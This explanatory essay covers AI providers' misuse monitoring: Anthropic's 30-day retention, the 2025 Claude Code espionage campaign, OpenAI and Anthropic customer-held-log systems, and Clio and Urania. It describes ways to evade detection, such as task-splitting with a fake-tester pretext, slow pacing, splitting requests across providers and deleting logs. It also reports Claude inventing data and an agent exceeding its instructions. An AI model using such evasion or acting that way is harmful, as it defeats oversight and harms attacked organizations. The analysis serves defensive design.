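A provider could do this calculation without keeping the text, by scoring each request, adding the score to a running total for the account and then deleting the words. Anthropic already kept classifier results for ZDR customers before June 2026, so it had much of what it needed for such a total.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough. One good reason to agree is that a classifier's score measures only what the classifier was designed to detect at the time. If Anthropic learns about a new trick on June 20, it cannot use old scores to find out who tried it on June 10. Another reason is that a score leaves out the repeated phrases and names of targets that could link one account to another.

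Anthropic needed stored transcripts to check for misuse after a mistake of its own. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting for outside workers who give feedback on Claude's answers turned off both the filters that block dangerous biology requests and the record of what those filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges in that time, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its models. Anthropic ran a new classifier over the transcripts it still had. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them.

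The faulty setting had stopped Anthropic from recording scores, so it would have had nothing to check if it had relied on them alone. But a 30-day window would have covered only the last month of the eleven-month gap.

Stored text may also help honest users, because engineers can study the harmless requests that a filter blocked and adjust the filter. Forrester lists reducing these false positives among Anthropic's stated purposes for keeping the text.

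### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best public evidence that cross-session detection works is a case from nine months before the rule. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent, and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to break into other organizations' computers.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers divided their work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and pretended to be running defensive tests for a security company.

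Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in mainly to approve important decisions. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's shorter summary first gave the speed as thousands per second, but Anthropic corrected this a day later.

The pretense worked for a while, but "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This is consistent with the arithmetic, in which weak evidence from each task adds up over a long series.

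Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities. Old requests are useful for this kind of investigation as well as for the initial detection. If Anthropic had deleted each prompt immediately, it could still have watched what the attackers did next, but it would have had trouble identifying the organizations they had already targeted.

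The attackers still broke into a few of their targets. Anthropic has not published how long the attackers were active before the first alarm, so outsiders cannot judge whether faster detection would have prevented those breaches.

### What outsiders doubted

Several security experts were unconvinced by Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else does. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt".

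Kevin Beaumont, also a security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that other organizations could look for in their systems. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to a US senator who was alarmed by the report, telling him that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him. LeCun meant that AI companies were using fear to get rules that would favor them.

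MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, has since added the campaign and attributes it to a group likely connected to China. The entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it provides little independent confirmation.

Most of these doubts concern how much Claude did on its own. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, which the attackers had to check. But Anthropic could see the requests passing through its systems whether Claude did 90% of the work or half of it. Beaumont's complaint weakens the case for retention more, because without technical evidence the public has to trust Anthropic's account of how it detected the group and what the group achieved.

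The campaign is good evidence for analyzing many requests together, but weaker evidence for storing the requests of banks and hospitals approved for ZDR. Anthropic caught the attackers under its old retention terms and has not said that any of them had ZDR. Customers need the company's approval for ZDR, so a spy with a new account might not get it.

### Stolen accounts

An approved customer's account can still become dangerous if someone steals its credentials. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's account or API key against that customer's own systems, employees or clients, and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. The researcher considers this a better-grounded reason for the rule than the official one, and compares the rule to ordinary security logging.

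Suppose an insurer has used Claude for a year to summarize claims, and then its account starts sending requests to explore the insurer's network at three in the morning. Each request might look like routine technical work. The change is obvious only to someone who knows what the account usually does, and the insurer would presumably want to hear about it.

Some ZDR customers build products on Claude and pass along requests from their own users, whom Anthropic has never approved. A malicious user of such a product could benefit from a privacy arrangement meant for the company that sells it.

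Storing requests helps only if people or software examine them. Anthropic's monitors checked just 0.2% of requests in one part of its internal traffic, and rud.is found that all the cyber incidents behind a higher risk rating had happened there. Those figures do not cover the data that customers must now let Anthropic retain, which automated systems assess for harmful content. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, includes building a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks across many users with little or no human involvement. Software would then analyze more customer data, though fewer employees might read it.

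### The objections from banks, hospitals and law firms

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models. One reason was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR allows some storage of personal data, but a company has to justify how long it keeps the data and control who handles it, which is harder if an outside company stores every prompt.

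Anthropic heard more specific complaints when it consulted over 100 customers. If a bank lets another company store its data, it may have to notify all its clients and change its contracts with them. Many customers must also follow strict rules about who may see certain information, such as drug-safety reports or legally privileged documents. Their own employees are trained and cleared to review this material, but Anthropic's reviewers are not. A small team and a tamper-proof access log would therefore not satisfy a law firm whose clients had agreed to let only the firm read their files.

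Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 soon after the launch. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*, the company worried that employees might accidentally share confidential information, and its legal and compliance teams were reviewing how Anthropic stores prompts, replies and flagged content. The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft kept selling the model to its customers. Those customers could decide for themselves whether to accept the retention rule, but Microsoft was responsible for the information in its own employees' prompts.

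Declining to use the model may not be enough to avoid the rule. Forrester warns that any software supplier could switch its product to Fable 5 before its customers have assessed the change. A supplier might then send a hospital's data to the model even though the hospital had rejected it.

Forrester also notes that the 30-day period appears in a White House executive order about sharing new models with the government before release, and suggests that safety monitoring and possible government access are now closely related. The matching number is weak evidence of a connection, because Anthropic was already deleting ordinary API data within 30 days, which is a simpler explanation for its choice.

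Anthropic predicted in its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Axios, that the decision would be unpopular with customers used to ZDR and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. But it considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Its willingness to lose business is some evidence that it believed this, since a company has little reason to invent a safety need that drives away customers such as banks.

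Less than three months after the 30-day rule took effect, Anthropic announced a replacement that lets customers hold the logs themselves. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal business applications. Everyone else was still under the 30-day rule in December. Anthropic apparently judged that it could tolerate less monitoring of selected businesses for a few months, though its real-time classifiers still check their requests.

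### What a 30-day window still misses

A patient attacker can spread the work over more than 30 days. Someone who sends one suspicious request a week leaves at most five in any 30-day window, which raises one-in-a-million odds to only 32 in a million. If Anthropic could see all 20 requests sent over about five months, the odds would be even.

Working slowly limits what an attacker can do. Nobody could run an operation like the 2025 campaign, with its thousands of requests, at one request a week. Work on a biological weapon might fit that pace better. According to Anthropic's risk report, serious help with such a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks, but a careful group could spread this over months. Anthropic keeps text for two years if a classifier flags it, but this doesn't help with requests that each seem too ordinary to flag.

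Attackers can also divide their work between companies. If someone sends ten of the 20 requests to Claude and ten to ChatGPT, each provider sees odds of only about one in 1,000, even if both keep everything. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the Claude part of the 2025 campaign. Providers could combine their logs, but a bank that objects to one AI company storing its prompts is unlikely to want several to have them.

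Longer storage would not help with requests that look legitimate throughout. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because the attackers kept it going. A shorter attack on a single company might have left a complete history that looked like an honest tester's. The two would differ in whether the target had agreed to the test, which Anthropic could not reliably learn from the prompts.

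## OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for checking logs that customers hold

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to detect misuse spread over many requests without keeping their business customers' data. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. With either system, a bank can keep its employees' prompts and the model's replies in its own storage while software searches them for signs of an attack.

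The systems differ mainly in who hears about a problem. OpenAI receives a short signal with the type of activity and its severity, and decides whether to act. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate.

### How the two systems compare

OpenAI already checks each interaction separately for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Private Safety Processing extends those checks to patterns across related interactions.

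EFS analyzes a rolling window of recent traffic. According to Anthropic, it looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that EFS can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Pogorelec mentions an operation against about 50 organizations in which one agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A check of any single session would have covered only part of the operation.

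The table compares the systems as the two companies and Pogorelec describe them.

| | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | On the customer's infrastructure, or in OpenAI's storage (an option still in development in August) | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the checks | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their own AI platforms |
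| What the customer receives | The full alert | A report without prompts or replies |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity | No conversation text; it is unclear whether they see the alerts |
| Who reviews the text | The customer | The customer |
| Who acts on an alert | OpenAI, and the customer internally | The customer |

EFS customers decide separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A company that chose only its own storage would have the logs in its own account, but Anthropic's reviewers might still be able to open flagged conversations.

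### What customer-held keys protect against

The provider's software must be able to read encrypted logs to check them. Cloud companies usually allow this through a key service that the customer controls. To read a stored conversation, a program sends a request to the service. The service checks the customer's rules, records the request and, if the rules allow it, gives the program what it needs to decrypt the text. The program then has a readable copy in memory while it works.

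This arrangement protects well against an OpenAI employee who browses the storage or a thief who copies it, since both would find only scrambled data. The customer can also cut off the software's access at any time. But the keys do not control what the approved software does with the text after decrypting it. OpenAI promises that its personnel have no copy of the keys, but its automated systems still need to read the text.

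The same is true of EFS. Customers who use their own storage pay their cloud company to read the data and move it out of the account. These fees suggest that in some setups the software copies the text elsewhere to analyze it. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stays in that company's environment, according to Pogorelec.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) could give customers better evidence. The review software would run inside the TEE, and the key service would use remote attestation to withhold keys from any version the customer had not approved, such as one that copied whole conversations.

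OpenAI published a white paper about its system on September 22, 2026. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) briefly describe the system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, which proposes letting users inspect a record of everything that leaves a sealed assistant. They say that software reviews prompts and responses for safety, and that each review can release only predefined signals of limited size. They do not discuss whether the software runs in a TEE, whether customers can verify it through remote attestation or how many different signals exist, so these details remain unverified.

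Shiina and colleagues also write that the system reviews "individual prompts and responses", whereas OpenAI emphasizes patterns across interactions in its announcement. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software scores each exchange using earlier ones as context. The researchers add that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on running models in sealed hardware, but this does not show that either company uses such hardware to check customers' logs.

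### How much a short signal can reveal

If the software can report eight types of activity at four levels of severity, or report nothing, there are 33 possible results. One review can therefore reveal only about five bits of information, equivalent to five yes-or-no answers. A few pages of conversation contain far more than that, so the result could not carry an employee's medical history.

Repeated reviews weaken this limit. Four reviews of the same conversation under different rules could produce 33⁴ (about 1.2 million) combinations of results, enough to single out the conversation about as well as the 20 yes-or-no questions in the earlier example. Ordinary safety rules would reveal much less, because almost every result would be "nothing", but the provider chooses the rules. Shiina and colleagues call this cumulative disclosure an open issue.

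The provider could limit how many times its software may review the same text. But one of the main reasons to keep logs is to search old ones for newly discovered tricks, and the limit would make that difficult.

### An alert at a bank

Suppose that over two weeks, a bank's account sends 20 requests about mapping the bank's network, finding stored passwords and avoiding security alarms.

With Private Safety Processing:

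1. The software connects the requests and classifies them as, for example, a cyberattack of high severity.
2. OpenAI receives the category and severity. The bank receives the full alert.
3. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account. Its staff cannot open the conversations, even after the software has flagged them.
4. The bank finds the requests in its own logs. If it disagrees with OpenAI's decision, it can appeal and choose to send some of the text as evidence.

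With EFS:

1. The software connects the requests and creates a report called a Safety Case.
2. The bank's security team retrieves the case from its cloud storage or through an API. It can also have cases appear alongside the alerts from its other security software.
3. The team finds the requests in the bank's logs and decides what to do.

The requests may be harmless because the bank hired people to test its defenses. An AI provider cannot reliably tell this from the prompts, but the bank's security chief can check in a few minutes. With EFS, the chief closes the case and the testing continues.

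With OpenAI's system, a false alarm may be more disruptive. If OpenAI has already restricted the account, the bank has to persuade people who have seen only a category and a severity. It could send the testing contract and a few of the prompts, which would probably be enough. A law firm might not be allowed to show OpenAI its prompts, because they contain its clients' secrets. It could describe the work in general terms, but OpenAI would have to take its word for it.

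The requests could also come from a thief who has stolen the bank's API key. The bank would then be the victim, with a strong reason to act, and could cancel the key immediately. OpenAI might receive the same signal for the thief as for the hired tester. If OpenAI suspended the account in both cases, it would stop the thief but also interrupt the bank's legitimate work.

### Customers as reviewers

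The best argument for having customers review alerts is that the bank knows its own staff and projects. Customer review also resolves the objection, described earlier, that Anthropic's reviewers are not cleared to see some of the material.

Sharing the work among customers also makes it manageable. Suppose 50,000 employees at a bank use Claude and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them in a month. The bank would then have 50 false alarms to review, which would take a little over eight hours at ten minutes each. In the earlier example of an assistant with a billion users, the provider needed more than 90 full-time reviewers to handle the same error rate.

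However, employees may lose some privacy. Under ordinary ZDR, a company could choose to keep no record of what its staff asked an assistant. The Stack points out that Anthropic's new system still requires customers to store data that its software can monitor. If an employee asks the work assistant about a lump in her breast, the question goes into a log that her employer controls. The employer's rules may forbid anyone to open the log without an alert, but the employer can change them.

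ZDR removes the provider's stored copy of conversations, but customer-held logs create another, which people outside the company may also seek. A court can order a bank to produce its conversations with Claude, and a hacker can try to steal them from the bank's cloud account.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly said of OpenAI's system that ZDR moves the burden of investigating incidents to the customer but doesn't remove it. His comments appear in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese report on the preview. A large bank already has investigators for this work, but a 20-person software company may have nobody who can tell a serious attack from an odd debugging session.

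### When the customer is the offender

If the account belongs to a small company whose owner uses it to break into other businesses, EFS would send the alert to the owner, who could then change tactics. EFS might also help the owner practice avoiding detection, because a week without alerts would suggest that the new methods had gone unnoticed.

OpenAI's system handles this case better, since OpenAI would receive the category and severity and could close the account. But the owner would receive the full alert, and so would know more about the evidence than OpenAI. If the owner appealed, they could send OpenAI only a few innocent requests.

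Reporting the owner to the police would also be difficult. OpenAI could say that its software had detected a probable cyberattack, but it could not supply the conversations. The police would have to get them from the owner's storage, and the owner might delete them first.

Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible customers, so a criminal would first have to pass as a legitimate business. This should keep out many offenders, though not a dishonest employee of a real bank. If that employee works on the security team, an EFS alert about them could be sent to them. The bank can reduce this risk by sending alerts to two departments, but the provider cannot easily tell whether the bank has done this.

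### What Anthropic itself learns

Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all traffic from customers with temporary ZDR on its strongest models. These classifiers can catch a single request for help with a nerve agent, and the company can act on what they find without seeing a stored log.

What Anthropic learns about patterns across requests is less clear. Its September announcement states that flags go directly to the customer, with "no Anthropic human review required". Pogorelec goes further and reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can review the conversations. Neither account establishes whether Anthropic receives a copy of each Safety Case, a monthly count or nothing at all.

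Even a count of serious cases could be useful. If one customer had 40 in a month and kept sending the same kinds of requests, Anthropic could ask the customer about them. Without a count, it would have to rely on the customer or its real-time classifiers. Anthropic may learn even less on Amazon's and Google's platforms, where the cloud company runs the checks.

Willing advises buyers to ask exactly what "zero retention" covers, including whether it applies to metadata, safety signals and telemetry (technical data about how a product is running). A company can truthfully say it stores no prompts while still recording which customer triggered a biology alert and when.

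Anthropic may also find it harder to correct its mistakes. It does not use the stored conversations to train its classifiers, according to Pogorelec. If the software keeps flagging harmless vaccine research, Anthropic's engineers may not find out why unless a customer tells them.

### Attacks that use several customers' accounts

Suppose an attacker steals API keys from ten companies and sends two suspicious requests through each. As in the earlier calculation, assume that one user in a million is an attacker and that each independent suspicious request doubles the odds that the sender is one. Counting only the two requests in any one company's log raises the odds to four in a million, but counting all 20 raises them to about even.

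To connect the requests, the software has to read all ten logs and keep some information from each, because, as Gogia notes, no system can detect behavior over time without storing something. It could keep a few numbers rather than text, but it would still be combining information from different companies' conversations.

OpenAI wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, and Anthropic says that good detection requires comparing activity "across time and accounts". Neither company says in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. Many attacks on a single large company may involve only that company's accounts, so the systems could still be useful even if they can't compare accounts across customers.

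Short signals alone would not solve the problem. If OpenAI receives low-severity cyber alerts from ten customers in a week, they may come from one attacker or from ten programmers each fixing a security flaw.

Private set intersection, the method Apple planned to use for photos, might help a little. It could show that the same attacker's server address appears in several companies' logs without revealing the rest of those logs. However, it works best for exact matches and would not match two requests that have the same aim but different wording. Comparing their meanings would probably require each company to share a numerical summary of its text, which can reveal a good deal about what someone wrote.

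### Ignored alerts and missing logs

An EFS alert that arrives on Friday night may wait until Monday if the customer has a small security team. In the attack on an Argentine healthcare organization described earlier, an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. OpenAI depends less on the customer's speed because it receives its own signal and can suspend the account, but it has to act on less information.

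Customers can also withhold the logs. They store the data under their own retention policies, according to The Stack. If a company deletes everything after three days, the software cannot connect requests made more than three days apart. A customer could also cut off the software's access to the keys, either to hide something or because an administrator changed the wrong setting.

The provider should be able to notice most of these gaps, since it knows how many requests it has answered. It could store a hash of each request, then check that the customer's log contains a matching entry. This would reveal deleted or altered entries without the provider keeping the text. The provider could then withdraw its strongest models from customers whose logs were incomplete.

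Neither company's announcement includes such a rule or a minimum time that customers must keep their logs. If these conditions exist only in private contracts, outsiders cannot judge how easily a customer could avoid the checks.

### Updates that widen what the software flags

The providers will need to update their software as attackers find new tricks. Those updates could also make the software flag more kinds of behavior. A rule for stolen credentials might expand to cover employees who share a password, and a rule for biological weapons might expand to most work with viruses. The signal would be as short as before but would apply to many more people.

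Customers have some protection because they receive the alerts. If a hospital's weekly total jumped from two to 60, its security team would ask why. Large banks can also bargain over changes in a way individual users cannot. But customers would not necessarily notice a hidden rule whose results went only to the provider.

Remote attestation could expose a secret update, and customers could insist on approving each new version. Waiting for their approval would slow urgent fixes, and a customer who was secretly an attacker could study the rules before they took effect. Independent auditors could inspect the rules instead, much as Apple planned to let auditors check its list of images. Customers would then have to trust both the auditors and the company that chose them.

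### Suspected child abuse images

OpenAI's staff may still see some of a ZDR customer's content because of the exception for suspected child abuse images described earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also notes that this exception applies even to customers who store everything else themselves.

Most companies will probably never upload such an image. A children's hospital is more likely to be affected, because a doctor's photograph of a rash or an injury could trigger a classifier. An OpenAI reviewer might then open a picture that the hospital's rules forbid outsiders to see.

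The legal duty to report such images also applies to Anthropic, although its EFS announcement doesn't mention them.

### Why the systems leave out consumers

OpenAI designed its system for eligible business and API customers. Axios reports that people with Free, Plus, Go and Pro accounts keep their existing data settings. Anthropic's 30-day policy still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise program who use its strongest models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

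EFS would make little sense for an individual. It works for organizations because the person who causes an alert is usually not the one who receives it. If a man used his own account to plan a poisoning, he would receive the alert himself. Most people also have no cloud storage account set up for security logs.

OpenAI's system would be easier to adapt. OpenAI could store a person's chats under a key that only that person controls, let software check them, and receive a category and severity if the software found a problem. This would give people much more privacy than the present rules, which allow staff to open flagged chats.

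But OpenAI would have to decide how to handle false alarms, such as the roughly one million harmless people flagged in the earlier example. It could ask each of them to share the conversation or lose their account. A novelist might agree, but someone who had written about being abused might prefer to lose the account. OpenAI would also find it difficult to report an urgent threat to the police without the text of the conversation.

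### The argument that privacy can improve safety

In the 2026 USENIX Security talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, challenged the idea that providers must trade privacy for safety. Tetali argued that encryption, confidential computing (the use of TEEs) and remote attestation can support strong safeguards "without making routine human access the default". These methods can also give users guarantees that outsiders can check, which a written policy alone cannot.

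The argument is right about a customer that already has ordinary ZDR. If a bank with ordinary ZDR adopts customer-held logs, automated software can find patterns that checking each request separately would miss, and the provider's staff still cannot read the conversations. The bank gives up some privacy because it has to keep logs and let software read them, but the gain in detection could be large.

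A monitoring system that gives customers more privacy may catch more misuse than a stricter one, because more customers may accept it. Some banks and law firms could not accept Anthropic's 30-day rule. If such a firm ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead, no AI provider could detect misuse there.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers can open a flagged conversation, compare it with others and search old text for a new trick. Customer-held logs protect the data better from the provider, but they leave much of that investigation to customers, whose skill and motivation vary. OpenAI's signal also has to reveal some information to be useful, so the system is still a compromise between privacy and oversight.

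Tetali acknowledges several difficulties: trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates. A trust boundary separates the people and machines that can see the data from those that cannot. Incidents may be the hardest to handle. If an agent breaks into another company's computers overnight, the provider's engineers need the agent's records immediately, but they may have to wait for someone at the customer to send them.

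### What is available in December 2026

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that EFS entered public beta on November 24, 2026. Customers can use it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, including that platform's version on Amazon Web Services. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but customers pay for storage. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks organizations to apply for access, which is not guaranteed.

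The temporary ZDR arrangement covers Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not the more restricted Mythos models. It applies to internal business uses, and some companies that build products on Claude may also offer it to their own business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

OpenAI planned to start its rollout in September. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. Microsoft had reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, so it had a clear interest in an alternative. How far the rollout had progressed by December is uncertain.

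Customers helped shape both systems. For EFS, eight members of a financial security group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks spent months discussing the design, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. They discussed who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look. Wells Fargo later praised the result: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Such endorsements are good evidence that the design meets banks' needs, but banks cannot judge how many attackers it would catch elsewhere.

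Outside experts have mostly had to work from the companies' descriptions. Gogia considers OpenAI's architecture feasible because security software has long relied on indicators derived from data instead of the data itself. Gogia thinks the difficult part is verifying that the architecture works as promised, CBINEWS reports.

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. An independent tester could measure both by hiding simulated attacks in the ordinary traffic of a bank that volunteers. The tester would record how many attacks the software found, how many harmless employees it flagged and how long the bank's staff took to respond.

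## Clio and Urania: studying usage without reading individual chats

OpenAI and Anthropic have systems that check customers' logs for individual accounts causing harm. A provider can also study usage across large numbers of people, for example to learn whether requests for fake product reviews doubled last month. Software can do this by summarizing many conversations, without any employee opening one.

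In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying usage without reading individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare it to Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is but not who made it. Six months later, Google researchers published Urania, a similar tool with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

### How Clio works

Suppose a woman asks Claude for help with a job application to the only bakery in her village.

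1. A small version of Claude extracts features from the conversation, such as its language and what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so it might write, "The user asked for help with a job application."
2. Software turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and sorts the summaries into groups. The woman's request joins other job applications, including some in other languages.
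3. A larger version of Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Another model scores each description for privacy and removes those that could identify a person, a small business or a tiny village.

Clio then arranges the remaining groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings that an analyst can browse. In 2024 the whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

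### How accurate and private it was

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, which are the ones a safety team cares about most. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test chats.

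In Clio's privacy audit, a model scored 5,000 real conversations at several stages of processing. About 10% of the original chats contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final group descriptions had a failing score. The scoring model was itself a version of Claude, though it had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The audit used ordinary conversations, so it could not show how well Clio would protect a secret from someone trying to extract it.

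### The misuse Clio found

Clio found a network of automated accounts used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but they were all part of a spam operation. Clio also found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt to produce sexual role-play, and several used to resell access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some that a search for identical phrases would have missed.

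To take action against these accounts, Anthropic had to give up much of Clio's privacy protection. For safety work, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. A few authorized employees see those results, and reviewers may then read the suspicious conversations. Anthropic's promise to extract only general patterns, made in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, applies to research and product analysis. In a safety investigation, Clio mainly helps reviewers decide which chats to read.

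Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

### Clio since 2024

Anthropic has since used Clio to study which work tasks people bring to Claude, and has renamed it Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that in over half of the conversations in Stanford's study, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. The researchers saw only groups of conversations and their sizes. When a group showed people breaking the rules, Anthropic passed the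 aggregate results to its safety team.

Nobody reads the underlying chats in these studies, so mistakes are hard to notice. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. A badly worded question could likewise lead a safety team to believe there was a wave of abuse when there wasn't.

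Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. They could not, although they linked one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) are less confident that Clio protects privacy. They built their own copy of Clio and added invented medical chats to a collection of real public ones. An attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom planted chats designed to make Clio reveal the target's illness. In a test with 1,000 ordinary chats, the attack confidently recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, depending on the models Clio used. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, it succeeded in only 2% of cases, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

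Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because the attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when a study was collecting data, and the chats would have to survive random sampling from a huge amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. The experiment shows that Clio's privacy depends on how hard an attack is in practice, since no theorem limits what the descriptions can reveal. It is not evidence that anyone has extracted a secret from the real Clio.

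### How Urania replaces rules of thumb with a guarantee

Kairouz also worked on *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which does have such a theorem. It uses differential privacy to limit how much any one conversation can affect the published summaries. A smaller ε again means more privacy, and a second parameter, δ (delta), allows a tiny extra probability beyond the limit set by ε.

Urania starts much as Clio does, by summarizing each conversation and turning the summary into numbers. The later steps add random noise:

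1. The software finds the centers of the groups with a method that keeps any single conversation from having much influence. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest center.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
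4. A model writes the group's summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

Clio relies on a model following an instruction to leave out private details. Urania's guarantee holds whatever the model in the last step writes, because the keywords it receives are already safe to publish.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, their simplified version of Clio, on a public collection of chats. The table shows what share of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found. The total ε includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

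| ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |

The loss of quality is severe, with the number of groups falling from about 3,700 to 300 at the strictest setting. The setting that preserved 72% of the topics has a very weak formal guarantee, because an ε of 17 allows some results to be up to 24 million times as likely with a particular conversation in the data as without it. This is a worst-case limit, and the actual leakage may be far smaller.

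A small experiment on leakage was inconclusive. In 100 of 200 runs, the researchers hid one sensitive chat among 99 others. They then tried to tell from the summaries whether it was there in each run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. With so few runs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Urania's summaries are also vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Language model judges preferred Urania's summaries 62 to 70% of the time, but they gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5. Vagueness would probably matter more to a safety team than to these judges, because a summary like "document preparation" could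 hide a surge in requests for forged passports.

Google has nevertheless used Urania to analyze conversations in which people ask Nano Banana, its image generator, to create or edit pictures (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, 2026).

### Why 5,000 people show up and one person does not

Suppose that in one month, 5,000 people each have one conversation about a fake investment scheme, and a model chooses "investment" as a keyword for each conversation. That month, one man describes a plan to attack a nursing home called Elmwood, and the model chooses "Elmwood" as a keyword for his conversation.

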